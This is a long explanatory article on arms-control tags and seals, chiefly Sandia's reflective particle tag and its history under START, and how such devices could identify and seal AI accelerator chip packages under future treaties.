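# Arms-control tags and seals applied to semiconductor packages

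## What tags and seals do, and what a chip package is

Tags and seals are devices that arms-control and nuclear inspectors leave on the objects they inspect. An inspector may see a missile base or a nuclear store for only a few days a year, and the host, the party that owns the objects, has them to itself the rest of the time. A tag lets the returning inspector confirm that an object is the one on the register, and a seal shows whether anyone opened a container, a door or an instrument between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear sites, has used metal seals since the 1960s, and the United States paid for years of work on tags for strategic missiles. Researchers who design international agreements on artificial intelligence now propose putting similar devices on computer chips. These would be applied to the chip package, the housing that protects a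 piece of silicon and connects it to a circuit board.

A talk at ShmooCon (2010), a computer-security conference, defined a tag as a feature, applied or intrinsic, that identifies one object or container and no other. Glitter set in epoxy on a missile canister would be an applied tag; the pattern of fibres in the canister's own fibreglass wall could serve as an intrinsic one. "Unique identifier" is a wider term that covers any mark that tells one item from all the others, such as a painted serial number or a warehouse label. Unlike a warehouse label, a treaty tag sits for years with the party that has the most to gain from defeating it. Keith Tolk of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, thought that in some systems an adversary might spend several million dollars to duplicate a single tag (Tolk (1992), *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical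 Components*).

A seal records that someone has opened a container but, unlike a lock, isn't meant to keep them out (Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*). Tearing the seal off gains a cheat nothing, because the inspector will find it damaged or missing. The cheat has to open the container and leave behind a seal that looks untouched, and the obvious way is to replace the original with another of the same make. Every seal therefore needs a unique identifier. Jim Fuller, who managed tag development at the US Department of Energy in the early 1990s, made the same point when he wrote that all seals are tags, but not vice versa (Fuller (2006), in *US START TID Development Program*).

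Tags and seals both help maintain what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, the unbroken assurance between visits that an item is the same one and has not been altered. *Status of Non-Contact Handheld Imager for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, 2014) lists this among the purposes of a treaty tag, along with establishing that an item is accountable and giving evidence of tampering. Guards or cameras could provide the same assurance at greater cost. If that assurance lapses, the inspector has to establish from scratch what the item is.

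### How a tag fails

The host can counterfeit a tag and use the copy to pass off an undeclared object as the registered one. It can transfer the genuine tag from the registered object to another, which specialists also call lifting. Or it can leave the tag in place and alter the object.

Better tag technology helps against the first two but hardly at all against alteration. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, gave the example of a tank with an unremovable tag on its fender. Without touching the tag, the host can unbolt the fender and bolt it onto one tank after another as each passes the inspectors. They preferred to tag the turret, which is hard to remove or hide and makes up much of the tank's value, so a limit on turrets amounts to a limit on tanks. They also gave a worse example, a missile whose canister is tagged but not sealed.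 The host can replace the permitted missile with a prohibited one, which the tag will then wrongly identify as permitted. A seal on the canister closes that gap, but it requires more inspectors on site and makes maintenance more awkward.

A scheme in which the tag never touches the object has the same weakness. Under the "buddy tag" concept, a host holds one token for each declared warhead and shows inspectors the tokens, while the warheads stay in an area the inspectors may not enter. This removes the problem of tag transfer, but Glaser, DeLand and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* that the host could swap real warheads for mock-ups at essentially any time without the basic scheme detecting it.

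### Why arms control wanted tags

Arms-control tags were meant to help count weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished whole classes of missile, so one sighting of a banned missile would prove a violation. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), under negotiation from 1982, was meant to cut certain weapons to agreed numbers and leave the rest in service, so checking compliance required a count. Satellites could count silos and submarines, but were much less effective at counting missiles on trucks and trains, which could be moved and hidden and which nobody could gather in one place.

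Fetter and Garwin show why ordinary inspections are not enough to verify a limit on the number of missiles. Suppose inspectors find thirty missiles at one site in January, forty at a second in June and fifty at a third in December. They may have seen 120 different missiles, or as few as fifty that were moved between sites. If every permitted missile carries a tag, the limit becomes a ban on untagged missiles, and a single missile found anywhere without a valid tag is evidence of a violation.

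Their arithmetic suggests that this takes little searching. Suppose a host hides 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. If each inspection covers one percent of the area, and inspectors have a 20 percent chance of spotting any given missile there, each missile has a 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 chance of being found per inspection. The chance that inspectors find at least one is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. With four inspections a year, it rises to about 80 percent over two years, regardless of how many missiles the treaty allows.

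The calculation assumes that the host lets inspectors in. Fetter and Garwin doubted that it would if an untagged missile were on site, and expected the usable evidence to be refusals, delays and missiles hurried out of sight. Tags would not reveal a secret stockpile, but they would keep its missiles out of declared repair shops and test ranges, so a country that cheated would need separate, hidden ones.

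In the mid-1980s, the Department of Energy contracted Sandia to develop a tag for the first-stage motors of strategic missiles. Sandia developed the reflective particle tag, a clear adhesive full of mirror-like mineral flakes. In 1988 the Pentagon made the Defense Nuclear Agency its lead body for verification technology, and by 1989 American negotiators were arranging to demonstrate the tag to the Soviet delegation. According to *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994), neither this tag nor any other START tag from the Energy Department was then ready for production, and in September 1989 the Defense Nuclear Agency hired a contractor, BDM, to help prepare one. Fuller reports that another American laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, had defeated the first version of the tag in a test for the Joint Staff in 1988 or 1989.

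A broader programme followed, in which one laboratory developed each tag and another usually tried to defeat it. By Fuller's account, it was the culmination of about $30 million of spending over six years, and a Pentagon-led working group accepted two designs in 1991–92. These were an improved reflective particle tag and the ultrasonic intrinsic tag, which used sound to record the internal structure of a missile's casing. Fuller's slides from 2006 state that the Pentagon readied both for deployment. The contractor's report, which is more reliable on this point because it was written as the work ended, supports this only for the particle tag, of which ten working prototype systems went into the agency's archive. Readings of the ultrasonic tag too often failed to match earlier readings of the same tag. Its developers recommended shelving it, and the agency never took it to production.

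### What the treaties required

The treaty included none of this hardware. The U.S. State Department's text of the START I *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines a unique identifier as a "non-repeating alpha-numeric production number" that the inspected party applies with its own technology. The rule covered only intercontinental missiles for mobile launchers. Missiles that existed when the treaty was signed in July 1991 carried the number on the launch canister. Those that left the factory later carried one number on the canister and one on the first stage, and the inspected party had to declare which canister and first-stage numbers belonged together. Inspectors could read the numbers from a spot their escort chose.

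Fuller, who was a member of the working group, never learned why the high-security tags were dropped. He thought it plausible that one or both governments found them too complicated or intrusive, and equally plausible that the tags were dropped out of political expediency in Washington.

New START, which took effect in February 2011, extended identifiers to more weapons than START had covered. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities* requires one on every intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber. As under START, the inspected party applies the identifier with its own technology. The United States planned to use tail numbers for its bombers. A missile inside a submarine is out of view, so the annex requires the host to repeat the identifier directly on the launch tube. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* records that both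 governments had wanted a cheaper and simpler regime than START's. In 2013, the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on the Replication of Unique Identifiers* allowed the host to meet the launch-tube requirement with a sign on a stand or cone beside the hatch.

So neither treaty adopted a high-security tag. A number that the host paints on, or hangs on a cone, does not resist counterfeiting or transfer. Inspectors could still check the numbers, because each side declared them in advance and would have had to explain a missile with an undeclared number. Those checks have since ended. Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and stopped carrying out its verification provisions, according to a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).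 START's precedent for secure tags on chips is therefore a research programme, because the treaty itself used serial numbers in practice.

### Inside a chip package

The die is the thin rectangle of silicon that carries a chip's circuits and does the computing. It is brittle, and its electrical contacts are far too fine to solder directly onto an ordinary circuit board. The package protects the die and connects it to the board. Of the many ways to build a package, two represent the ends of the range that matters here.

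In a simple moulded package, the kind that holds a small controller chip, the manufacturer glues a die a few millimetres across onto a metal frame or small substrate and connects the two with wires thinner than a hair. A press then forces moulding compound, a black epoxy full of fine silica grains, around the assembly, and the epoxy hardens. Metal leads or pads remain exposed for soldering to the board. The manufacturer marks its name and the part number on top, usually with a laser. The package has no lid or screws, so anyone who wants to reach the die has to grind, cut or dissolve the epoxy. Failure-analysis laboratories routinely dissolve it with acid.

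A large AI accelerator, a chip that trains and runs big AI models in data centres, is an assembly of separate parts. The substrate, a stiff laminate of resin and copper several centimetres on a side, forms the base and connects the die's closely spaced contacts to the wider spacing a circuit board needs. The main die may measure around 800 square millimetres, and stacks of memory chips usually sit next to it, often on a shared layer of silicon called an interposer. The dies lie face down on thousands of tiny solder bumps. Liquid epoxy, called underfill, flows around the bumps and hardens, which keeps the bumps from cracking as the silicon and laminate expand at different rates. A metal lid, typically nickel-plated copper, covers the dies, with adhesive around its rim and a heat-conducting material between it and the silicon. Some accelerators have only a metal frame around the edge instead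 of a lid, and the cooling plate presses directly on the dies. A grid of solder balls on the underside, often several thousand, joins the package to its board, commonly a module that plugs into a server. A heat sink or cold plate covers the top face while the chip is running.

Fetter and Garwin's question about the tank applies to each of these parts. A tag on the board identifies only the board, and a competent repair shop can unsolder the package and mount another in its place. A tag on the lid identifies only the lid, which is glued on. The die is the closest equivalent to the turret because it contains most of what would matter for a treaty, but in a finished accelerator it is out of reach under metal. In the moulded package the die is just as hidden, but the surface an inspector could tag is part of the same solid block as the die.

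### Two jobs for a tag on a chip

The first use of tags is counting. If an agreement capped the number of AI accelerators a country may hold, tags could turn the cap into a ban on untagged accelerators, just as with missiles. The host's best ways to cheat would then be to counterfeit tags or to move them from dead chips to live ones. Accelerators already number in the millions. Arms controllers have considered tagging at scale once before, for a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that stood to limit more than 140,000 items in 21 countries (Fetter and Garwin 1990, in *Tags*). Fetter and Garwin thought tags were a promising way to monitor those items. Hill and colleagues report that BDM, in a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, concluded in August 1991 that tagging a large share of the equipment in operational units was impractical and probably non-negotiable. BDM recommended tags for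 aircraft and attack helicopters, and serial numbers for tracking the destruction and conversion of the rest.

The other job concerns far fewer chips. A verification chip is one whose output the parties to a treaty rely on to check compliance, for instance by recording how a data centre uses its accelerators. Rival governments would examine and approve such a chip, then leave it for years in a building that one of them controls. On each visit, the other side needs to confirm that the approved chip is still there, unaltered. Tolk called the substitution of identical components one of the easiest ways to defeat seals, secure containers and verification instruments, and a verification chip could be swapped in this way for one with the right markings and the wrong circuits. A forged tag on an accelerator hides only that accelerator, but a swapped verification chip can falsify every reading it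 gives from then on, so its tag has to be bound to the die and its package also has to work as a seal. Even a perfect tag would prove only that the chip is the one both sides approved, not that it was uncompromised when they approved it.

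## How a reflective particle tag resists copying and transfer

To copy a reflective particle tag, a forger has to reproduce the positions and angles of thousands of tiny reflective mineral particles in a thin film of clear resin. Moving the tag to another object requires removing the film in one piece, though it is designed to crumble. How hard each is depends on the tag's formulation, the surface under it and the device that reads it.

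### The recipe

The mirrors are flakes of specular hematite, a crystalline iron oxide that breaks into pieces with flat, shiny faces. An inspector spreads a mixture of flakes and liquid resin on the object, where it hardens and sticks. According to Tolk, Sandia chose hematite mainly because the flakes are irregular, so each outline has more detail for the reader to check and a forger to reproduce. In *Random Patterns and Biometrics for Counterfeit Deterrence*, Tolk adds that hematite flakes settle at more random angles than reflectors such as aluminised plastic film.

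Flake size has varied. In *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*, Merkle, Horak and colleagues describe how Sandia replaced its old hematite supply around 2010 with new ore from the same deposit, ground to match the original. The new flakes averaged 177 micrometres across, roughly twice the width of a human hair, with a standard deviation of 88. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues (2014) used flakes of about 80 micrometres in *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags*. A patent by Smartt, Sweatt and colleagues (2020), *Non-contact rapid reader system for reflective particle tags*, allows hematite to be replaced by any crystal that tends to break with flat faces, such as pyrite, silicon or sapphire, and gives 20 to 200 micrometres as the preferred face size.

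The original resin was an equal mix of two commercial products that harden under ultraviolet light. The recipe was 28 parts resin to 72 parts hematite flakes by weight. Because hematite is more than four times as dense as the plastic, the flakes fill only a little over a third of the film's volume, but they still shade the resin beneath them from the lamp. The hardened resin also blocks ultraviolet light, so the film never cures completely. Merkle and colleagues therefore tried a two-part epoxy, which hardens chemically in about five minutes and needs no lamp. However, the epoxy would need the same long security testing that the original resin had already undergone.

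Once hard, the resin must hold the flakes still for years. The ultraviolet-cured version turns from glassy to rubbery at 50°C, its glass transition temperature, and an accelerator under load can easily exceed that.

In the version made for a docking reader, the film sits in a flat frame fixed to the object. Off-centre pin holes and a notch let the reader fit only one way round, and a cover protects the film from knocks. A coded strip across the middle identifies the reference image for the software to fetch. An optional clear overcoat keeps out moisture and, if the inspector applies it properly, also makes the film harder to copy or transfer. The handheld reader was designed to view an area 15 millimetres square. A film that size could fit on the lid of a large accelerator, but many small moulded packages are narrower.

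### Why a flake's tilt matters

Suppose a camera with a lens 12 millimetres wide looks straight down at a tag from 10 centimetres away, and a lamp shines on the tag from 40 degrees to one side. A flat face sends the lamp's light straight up into the lens only if it leans halfway between the two, 20 degrees towards the lamp. (This ignores the bending of light at the surface of the resin, which changes the numbers but not the principle.)

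If that face tilts one degree too far, the reflected ray swings by two degrees, because the angles at which the light arrives and leaves both change. The ray then lands 3.5 millimetres off centre and still enters the camera lens. With an error of two degrees, it lands 7 millimetres off centre and misses the lens, so the flake looks dark. The cut-off is about 1.7 degrees, which is also the tolerance that Smartt and colleagues give for Sandia's docking reader. A lamp on the opposite side would leave this flake dark and light up others that tilt the other way.

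Each lamp produces reflections from a different set of flakes in the same film. Gonzales, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*, compared these sets using images of 244 tags lit from four directions. In 3,685 comparisons between images of the same tag under different lamps, the matching software found almost nothing in common. The scores were statistically indistinguishable from those for two different tags.

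A photograph glued over the object would fail this test because its dots stay the same whichever lamp is on. A copy with every flake in the right place but tilted at random would also fail, because most of the flakes that should shine would be dark. The forger has to match two position coordinates and two tilt angles for each flake that lights up under any of the lamps. If the reader also checks outlines, the forger has to find or make flakes of the right shape.

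### Bauder's principles

Don Bauder, who began this work at Sandia in the late 1970s, drew up four principles about copying, which Tolk reports:

- A forger with identical technology can duplicate any pattern made to a specified design.
- A forger can duplicate any surface feature, at every magnification practical for use in the field.
- A forger can duplicate any two-dimensional pattern, however complicated.
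- The hardest pattern to copy is a multidimensional one produced by random processes.

Tolk quotes the axiom "What one man can make, another can copy." Elsewhere, Tolk illustrates this for specified designs with the credit card hologram, which counterfeiters in Hong Kong had recently copied.

If these principles are right, they rule out holograms, engraving and print as secure tags. It doesn't follow that a random pattern with depth is safe, because forgers who can copy flat patterns may also be able to copy deep ones. Bauder claims only that such patterns are the hardest to copy. Randomness and depth need separate arguments, and the argument for randomness is much stronger.

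Sandia makes its reflective particle tags by stirring flakes into resin, and every batch comes out different, so buying the same equipment would not help a forger copy a particular tag. A hologram is easier to copy because its maker stamps it from a master with a machine that a counterfeiter can also buy. To copy a particle tag, a forger has to measure the original and then find another way to build it, placing thousands of reflectors one by one. Making the tag takes minutes, while copying it could take months, and copying would still take longer than making it even if the pattern were fairly simple.

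Depth makes a tag harder to copy only to the extent that the reader detects it. One photograph under one lamp is a two-dimensional pattern, which a forger can duplicate by Bauder's own reasoning. Adding lamps forces the forger to match the particles' tilts, but with four lamps a forgery still only has to reproduce four flat pictures. A sheet of microscopic mirrors, each etched at the correct angle, might do this with hardly any depth. Such a sheet would be a surface feature, which Bauder also considered copyable.

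Tolk's inspection routine offers some protection against this. The inspector uses a hand-held microscope to confirm that the reflections come from particles of the right size and shape that appear to be the right material. If the treaty also lets inspectors take randomly chosen tags home for laboratory analysis, Tolk expects that prospect to deter most attempts. Taking a tag that is glued to an expensive chip might mean taking the chip as well.

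Optical physical unclonable functions are objects whose disordered interior scatters light in a pattern that identifies them. In *Clones of the Unclonable*, Marakis and colleagues (2022) used nanoscale 3D printing to make several complex structures that scatter light in essentially the same way. Researchers had long assumed that even the manufacturer could not make two alike. An outsider without the construction plan still can't copy them, which suggests that a structure's depth can resist copying even when its design isn't random.

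This weakens the case for depth as a protection, but it is consistent with Bauder's view of specified designs, since the printer worked from a plan. An inspecting party therefore needs to know that its tag came from a random process. If the host supplies a tag that only looks random, it may have kept the plan and a duplicate. Inspectors can rule this out by stirring and spreading the resin themselves, but they could not do so for a pattern that arrived inside a finished chip.

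Marakis and colleagues' outsiders have to deal with light that scatters many times inside a disordered solid. Lio, Nocentini and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity and Unclonability of Optical Physical Unclonable Functions* that exact simulation is extremely demanding in three dimensions compared with two. In a particle tag, the light that matters bounces only once, off a flake face close enough to the surface to be seen. A host with a microscope and a few years can measure the position and tilt of each visible flake. Very little about the original stays hidden, so the tag's security has to come from the difficulty of building the copy.

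Tolk wrote in 1992 that nobody had demonstrated a practical process for copying a properly designed tag. The qualification "properly designed" matters because Livermore had defeated the first version a few years earlier. The statement also comes from the laboratory that developed the tag, and it predates the printing methods that Marakis and colleagues used. In 2014, Smartt and colleagues at Sandia warned that a single technical advance by an adversary could make such equipment obsolete.

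A tag's resistance to copying depends as much on the forger's budget as on the technique. Tolk thought that counterfeiters of a hundred-dollar note would probably mostly be deterred if each copy cost about a tenth of the face value. Accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so by the same rule a tag that cost several thousand to forge would deter an ordinary smuggler. A government evading a cap might value the chip well above its price, but it would have to pay for thousands of forgeries to gain much. For a verification chip, one forgery may be enough, so the relevant adversary is the one Tolk had in mind for treaties, with millions to spend on a single tag.

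### Moving the tag instead

The best defence against transfer, in Tolk's view, is a random pattern in the material of the object itself, which leaves nothing to lift. Where that isn't possible, Tolk rates it almost as secure to make the adhesive part of the pattern, provided the materials are right. An ordinary label has a layer of glue that a patient cheat can soften or slice through while the printed face stays whole. In a particle tag the glue holds the mirrors, so damage to one disturbs the other. (A newer kind of chip tag, read with terahertz waves, also uses particle-filled glue.)

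The film must stick to the surface more strongly than it holds together, so that prying at it cracks the resin and the pieces come away with their flakes out of place. If the bond to the surface is weaker, the film can come off whole.

Merkle and colleagues tested how well the ultraviolet-cured mixture grips a range of surfaces, including circuit board and microchips. They cleaned each surface with light abrasion and alcohol, embedded a small plunger in a thin layer of the mixture, and measured the force needed to pull it out. The historical recipe, at 72 percent hematite, was the weakest they tried. It gave way at less than 2.5 pounds per square inch (17 kilopascals) on every surface, while some mixtures with less hematite withstood more than 10. If that figure carries over to a tag 15 millimetres square, a straight pull of four newtons, about the weight of a can of soup, would remove it.

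A low reading would result either from a film that crumbles at a light touch, as Tolk wanted, or from one that pops off intact, which Tolk wanted to avoid. The mixtures tended to hold better on organic materials than on others, which suggests that the surface played some part. If the film had always broken internally, the material underneath should have made no difference. The old recipe may therefore grip the moulding compound around a small chip, which is organic, better than the lid of an accelerator, which is usually metal. This is only a hint, because Merkle and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the resin itself, which is difficult to cure evenly.

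The epoxy measured two to three orders of magnitude stronger in a conventional tensile test, with the film sandwiched between an aluminium plug and a disc of the test material. The samples typically broke inside the film, where a tag should break. Merkle and colleagues caution that the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, because they had not yet put the epoxy through the plunger test. The epoxy results cover circuit board, aluminium, stainless steel and painted steel, but not chips.

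When one epoxy sample was tested on painted steel at −50°C, the film held but the paint underneath gave way. A tag that comes off on a flake of paint is undamaged, so a cheat could glue it to something else. Stronger adhesive only moves the problem down to the next weakest layer. On an accelerator, that layer could be the nickel plating or the glue under the lid. On a moulded chip, a cheat might grind away the package from below and keep the top skin with the tag on it.

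A film that breaks is useful only if the inspector notices the damage. Software that tolerates wear will tend to accept a tag damaged in a botched transfer as well. One example is a matching rule that Bauder proposed for banknotes in 1983, described in the National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993). The rule models each reading as a transparency with *n* spots, of which a fraction *p* are clear. About *np* clear spots coincide when two readings of the same pattern line up, compared with only about *np*² when they don't. The ratio between the two is 1/*p*, and a high ratio means a match. If wear removes half of the clear spots, both counts fall by half and the expected ratio is still 1/*p*. That is useful for a crumpled banknote, but a tag that lost half its flakes while being prised off would get the same score on average.

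In 2009, Gonzales and colleagues at Sandia acknowledged that their software could not tell whether someone had altered a small area of a tag. They planned to find such areas by subtracting one image of the tag from another. A year or so later, Merkle and colleagues, also at Sandia, were still developing ways to tell an accidental scratch from a cut or a missing piece.

### Putting a number on security

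A docking reader has to touch the object, which some facility owners won't allow. Sandia built a handheld reader that works from 10 centimetres away, but it had to let in light over a wider range of angles to tolerate hand movement. This made it less sensitive to errors in a forged flake's tilt. Smartt and colleagues devised a figure of merit to compare the two readers and determine how much security had been lost.

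The figure has four inputs. *N* is the number of particles that appear in the images. *P* is the amount of detail in each particle's outline, which they estimated by dividing an assumed perimeter of 300 micrometres by the smallest spot the reader can resolve. Δθ is the tolerance on a particle's tilt and Δx the tolerance on the position of its centre. Their inputs and their result fit this form:

S ∝ (N × P) / (Δθ² × Δx)

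More particles and more detail raise the figure, and looser tolerances lower it.

| Input | Docking reader | Handheld reader | Effect on the handheld's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles visible, N | baseline | about 12 times as many | × 12 |
| Tilt tolerance, Δθ | ±1.7° | ±6° | ÷ 12.5 |
| Outline detail, P | 300 / 19 ≈ 16 | 300 / 12 = 25 | × 1.56 |
| Position tolerance, Δx | ±6.7 µm | ±3.4 µm | × 1.97 |

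The first two effects cancel almost exactly because of geometry. The directions in which a flake's face can point and still shine form a small disc around the ideal direction, and the area of a disc grows with the square of its radius. A reader that is 3.5 times more tolerant of tilt therefore detects about 12 times as many flakes, but the tilt of each provides about 12 times less information. The sharper camera accounts for the remaining gain of 1.56 × 1.97, or about three. Smartt and colleagues accordingly rated the handheld reader better by a factor of three, but they called the comparison very rough and concluded only that the new design had not significantly reduced security.

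The advantage of three depends on how position is counted in the figure. Tilt is squared because a face can lean in two directions. A flake can also be out of place in two directions, and squaring Δx as well would raise the advantage from three to six. Leaving out the outlines, which the reader may not check closely, would reduce it to two. The figure can support little more than the statement that the two readers are broadly comparable.

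A bigger difficulty is that the figure does not account for the danger of deliberate copying. Smartt and colleagues describe it as confidence that the tag's image is unique, but two tags will not match by accident. At the docking reader's precision, a field 15 millimetres square has room for about 1.25 million distinguishable positions, which a hundred bright flakes could occupy in more than 10⁴⁵⁰ different ways, before counting tilt or shape. The cost of making a deliberate copy depends on tools that the formula does not include.

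Smartt and colleagues acknowledge that no formalism gives an absolute value for the system's security, because security depends partly on how hard an adversary would find it to replicate an existing tag. The formula also omits depth, so a forger could satisfy it with every flake in a single plane, provided that the position, tilt and outline were right. It also assumes that the software enforces the tolerances, but the prototype accepted a tag if five percent of its image features matched, a threshold that its designers called arbitrary.

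### Newer particle tags

Most later designs add a property that a forger must match, besides position and tilt. *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, 2013) describes crushed glass particles with thin optical coatings that vary, so that each particle reflects red, green and blue light in different proportions. The team had made the particles but not yet tested them. A forger would need flakes in many colours as well as many shapes, and would have to choose the right one for each position.

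The Sandia National Laboratories patent *Tag and seal employing a micromachine artifact* describes adding at least one micromachined part of a known shape to the particles in the adhesive. Software looks for the shape, and a change in the number or form of these parts would suggest tampering. By Bauder's reasoning, the parts protect less well than the flakes around them, because anyone with the same fabrication equipment can make more. They would still stop a forger without that equipment, but probably not a state with its own chip industry.

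ITMO University in Russia has developed a civilian anti-counterfeiting tag that uses nanoparticles. The tag identifies each particle by its spectrum, which depends on the particle's internal structure, so a different particle in the same place gives the wrong reading. The university reports an information density of 930 bits per square micrometre and says that nobody can counterfeit the tag. The density adds little for a treaty, where a hundred hematite flakes are already enough to make a tag unique. The spectra are more useful, because a forger can't reproduce them by positioning particles alone. Reading them requires a spectrometer, which treaty partners would also have to agree to trust.

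Work on nuclear stores has moved in a similar direction, but more slowly. *Development of tamper-indicating devices to support the modernization of nuclear inventory management* (2025) describes seals for metal containers that combine radio identification with random features based on physical unclonable functions. The developers want a device that factories can mass-produce but whose copies differ enough to be authenticated individually. A tag for millions of accelerators would need the same properties. The developers had got as far as a conceptual design and a prototype.

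## How inspectors read a reflective particle tag

An inspector first reads a reflective particle tag on the day it goes onto the object. Once the resin has hardened, the inspector photographs the film under each of the reader's lamps in turn, and these photographs become the reference images. On later visits, an inspector repeats the photographs, and either software or a trained person compares them with the reference images to decide whether both sets show the same tag.

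### One inspection, step by step

Sandia's docking reader holds a camera and four lamps in fixed positions. The inspector takes the protective cover off the tag and attaches the reader to the frame around it. This puts the camera and lamps where they were for the reference images and keeps out room light. The lamps come on one at a time, and the camera records an image under each. The software then reads the tag's coded strip so that it can fetch the reference images without searching the whole register for a match. The code adds no security, since anyone could print another strip.

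Tolk describes the comparison in three steps. The software first separates the bright reflections from the background, which could otherwise cause errors. It then lines up the new image with the reference image taken under the same lamp, and calculates how well the two agree. It repeats the last two steps until the agreement stops improving. In the procedure that Gonzales and colleagues designed in 2009, the tag passes only if the images match for every lamp.

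Early readers left more of the work to the inspector. Some used instant-print cameras, which the inspector had to realign for each lamp. Others used 35mm film, which gave much sharper images but had to be developed before anyone could compare them. During that delay, the host could move or replace a suspect missile. For treaty work, Sandia settled on video cameras connected to a portable computer.

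With instant prints, inspectors compared the new pictures by eye with earlier ones they had brought along. Each print looks like a photograph of a starry sky, and Tolk found that experienced operators could match them very reliably by picking out "constellations". Anyone can spot an unrelated tag, because its pattern is completely different. But operators could not always tell if a constellation had moved slightly, so a careful counterfeit with the right constellations and small errors in each could get past them.

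Software can help inspectors compare images of a tag. Weeks, Phillips and colleagues (2012), in *Analog Video Authentication and Seal Verification Equipment Development*, used a program that aligns two images and flashes back and forth between them, so that small differences seem to blink. An inspector still has to judge whether a blinking spot is a forger's mistake or the result of a slightly misplaced camera.

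### Comparing whole images

Tolk gives two ways of measuring the agreement between images. Let R be the brightness of a pixel in the reference image and V the brightness of the same pixel in the new one, with the background already removed. The first method, correlation, multiplies the images together pixel by pixel. In a simple form, with the sums running over all pixels, it is:

C = Σ(R × V) / √(ΣR² × ΣV²)

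C is 1 if the images are identical and 0 if every bright spot in one image falls on a dark area of the other.

The second method subtracts one image from the other and compares the energy left over, meaning the sum of the squared brightness, with the energy in the originals:

E = Σ(R − V)² / (ΣR² + ΣV²)

Here identical images give 0 and images with no spots in common give 1. When the two images have the same total energy, E equals 1 − C, so the two methods give the same information. Sandia used subtraction because it was slightly easier to implement. It also produces a picture of where the images differ, which an inspector can examine.

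Suppose a tag shows 100 equally bright spots under one lamp, and a forger's copy has 90 of them in the right place and ten somewhere else. Then C is 0.9 and E is 0.1. Whether an inspector can detect the copy depends on the value of E when genuine tags are read again. If that value is usually 0.02, the copy stands out. If the reader sits a little differently each time and the value rises to 0.15, the copy will pass easily.

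### Matching local features

Gonzales and colleagues replaced the whole-image comparison with a method from computer vision that matches many small features separately. They wanted software that would reject a different or badly damaged tag but put up with weathering and small accidental damage. It works as follows:

1. The software looks for patches that keep nearly the same size as it raises the brightness cut-off between light and dark. One tag image contained 12,215 of them.
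2. It converts each patch into a list of 128 numbers that describes how brightness changes across it. The method, called the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), compensates for differences in size and rotation, so the software can compare lists from two images directly.
3. It pairs each patch with the most similar patch in the other image, but only if that match is at least 20 percent better than the next best.
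4. It picks three pairs at random, works out the shift, rotation and change of scale that would carry one image onto the other, and counts how many of the remaining pairs agree to within a pixel. After many tries it keeps the solution with the most support.

The score, which they call the match percentage, is the number of supporting pairs divided by the number of patches in the new image.

Gonzales and colleagues tested this on 4,932 images of their 244 tags, in about 1.2 million comparisons. When both images showed the same tag under the same lamp, an average of 45 percent of the patches matched. For all other pairs, the average was 0.02 percent. The extremes were much closer, with a lowest score of 3.28 percent for the same-tag, same-lamp pairs and a highest score of 0.46 percent for the others. The researchers traced the low scores among the matching pairs to out-of-focus images.

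They then added a check on the geometry. An inspector who lines up the camera properly should get nearly the same view each time, so the software rejects any solution that needs a shift of at least 100 pixels, a rotation of at least 2 degrees, or a scale change of at least 2 percent. All 1,005 genuine pairs and no false pairs passed this check, even with no minimum match percentage.

This is by far the largest of the three Sandia tests discussed here, and it suggests that two tags are very unlikely to match by chance. But every false pair consisted of ordinary images, either of two unrelated tags or of one tag lit by a different lamp in each image. Testers of fingerprint scanners call such comparisons "zero-effort" attempts because nobody is trying to deceive the scanner.

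### Why alignment carries so much of the security

According to Tolk, the reader generally has to return to within about one millimetre of its earlier position, because the pattern of reflections changes significantly beyond that. In a general description, Smartt and colleagues put the docking reader's angular tolerance at about one degree, somewhat tighter than the figure they calculated.

If the reader leans by one degree, its camera and lamps lean with it, and the image changes almost as if every flake had tilted one degree the other way. Some flakes go dark and others light up. The table below estimates how many of the originally bright flakes stay bright as the reader leans further. It uses the calculated tolerances of 1.7 degrees for the docking reader and 6 degrees for the handheld one. It assumes that the tilts of flakes near the ideal angle are spread evenly in all directions, and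 that each flake goes dark abruptly at the limit.

| Lean of the reader | Docking reader: flakes still bright | Handheld reader: flakes still bright |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 63% | 89% |
| 2° | 30% | 79% |
| 3.4° | 0% | 64% |

The same figures apply to a forger's errors. If a copy has every flake in the right place but each is tilted two degrees off, the docking reader will find about 30 percent of the expected bright spots. The handheld reader will find about 79 percent, the same as on a genuine tag if the inspector held the reader two degrees off. Smartt and colleagues expected errors of one to two degrees from a handheld unit, so the handheld reader has to tolerate errors that the docking reader would detect.

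Tight alignment therefore simplifies the software processing and lets the inspecting party set a strict standard for a match without rejecting genuine tags. The docking frame provides this alignment mechanically, but it needs a flat surface with room around the tag, which a chip on a crowded circuit board may not have.

### The 2010 prototype

Around 2010, Merkle and colleagues tested a prototype reader that had a digital camera and lamps on a rigid body, connected to a battery-powered laptop. The operator aligned the reader by eye, moving it until marks under the tag's clear resin matched guide lines on the laptop's screen. Character-recognition software read the tag's printed label, which had a three-letter location code and a four-digit item number. The prototype used only two lighting angles for simplicity, but Merkle and colleagues expected field versions to use more.

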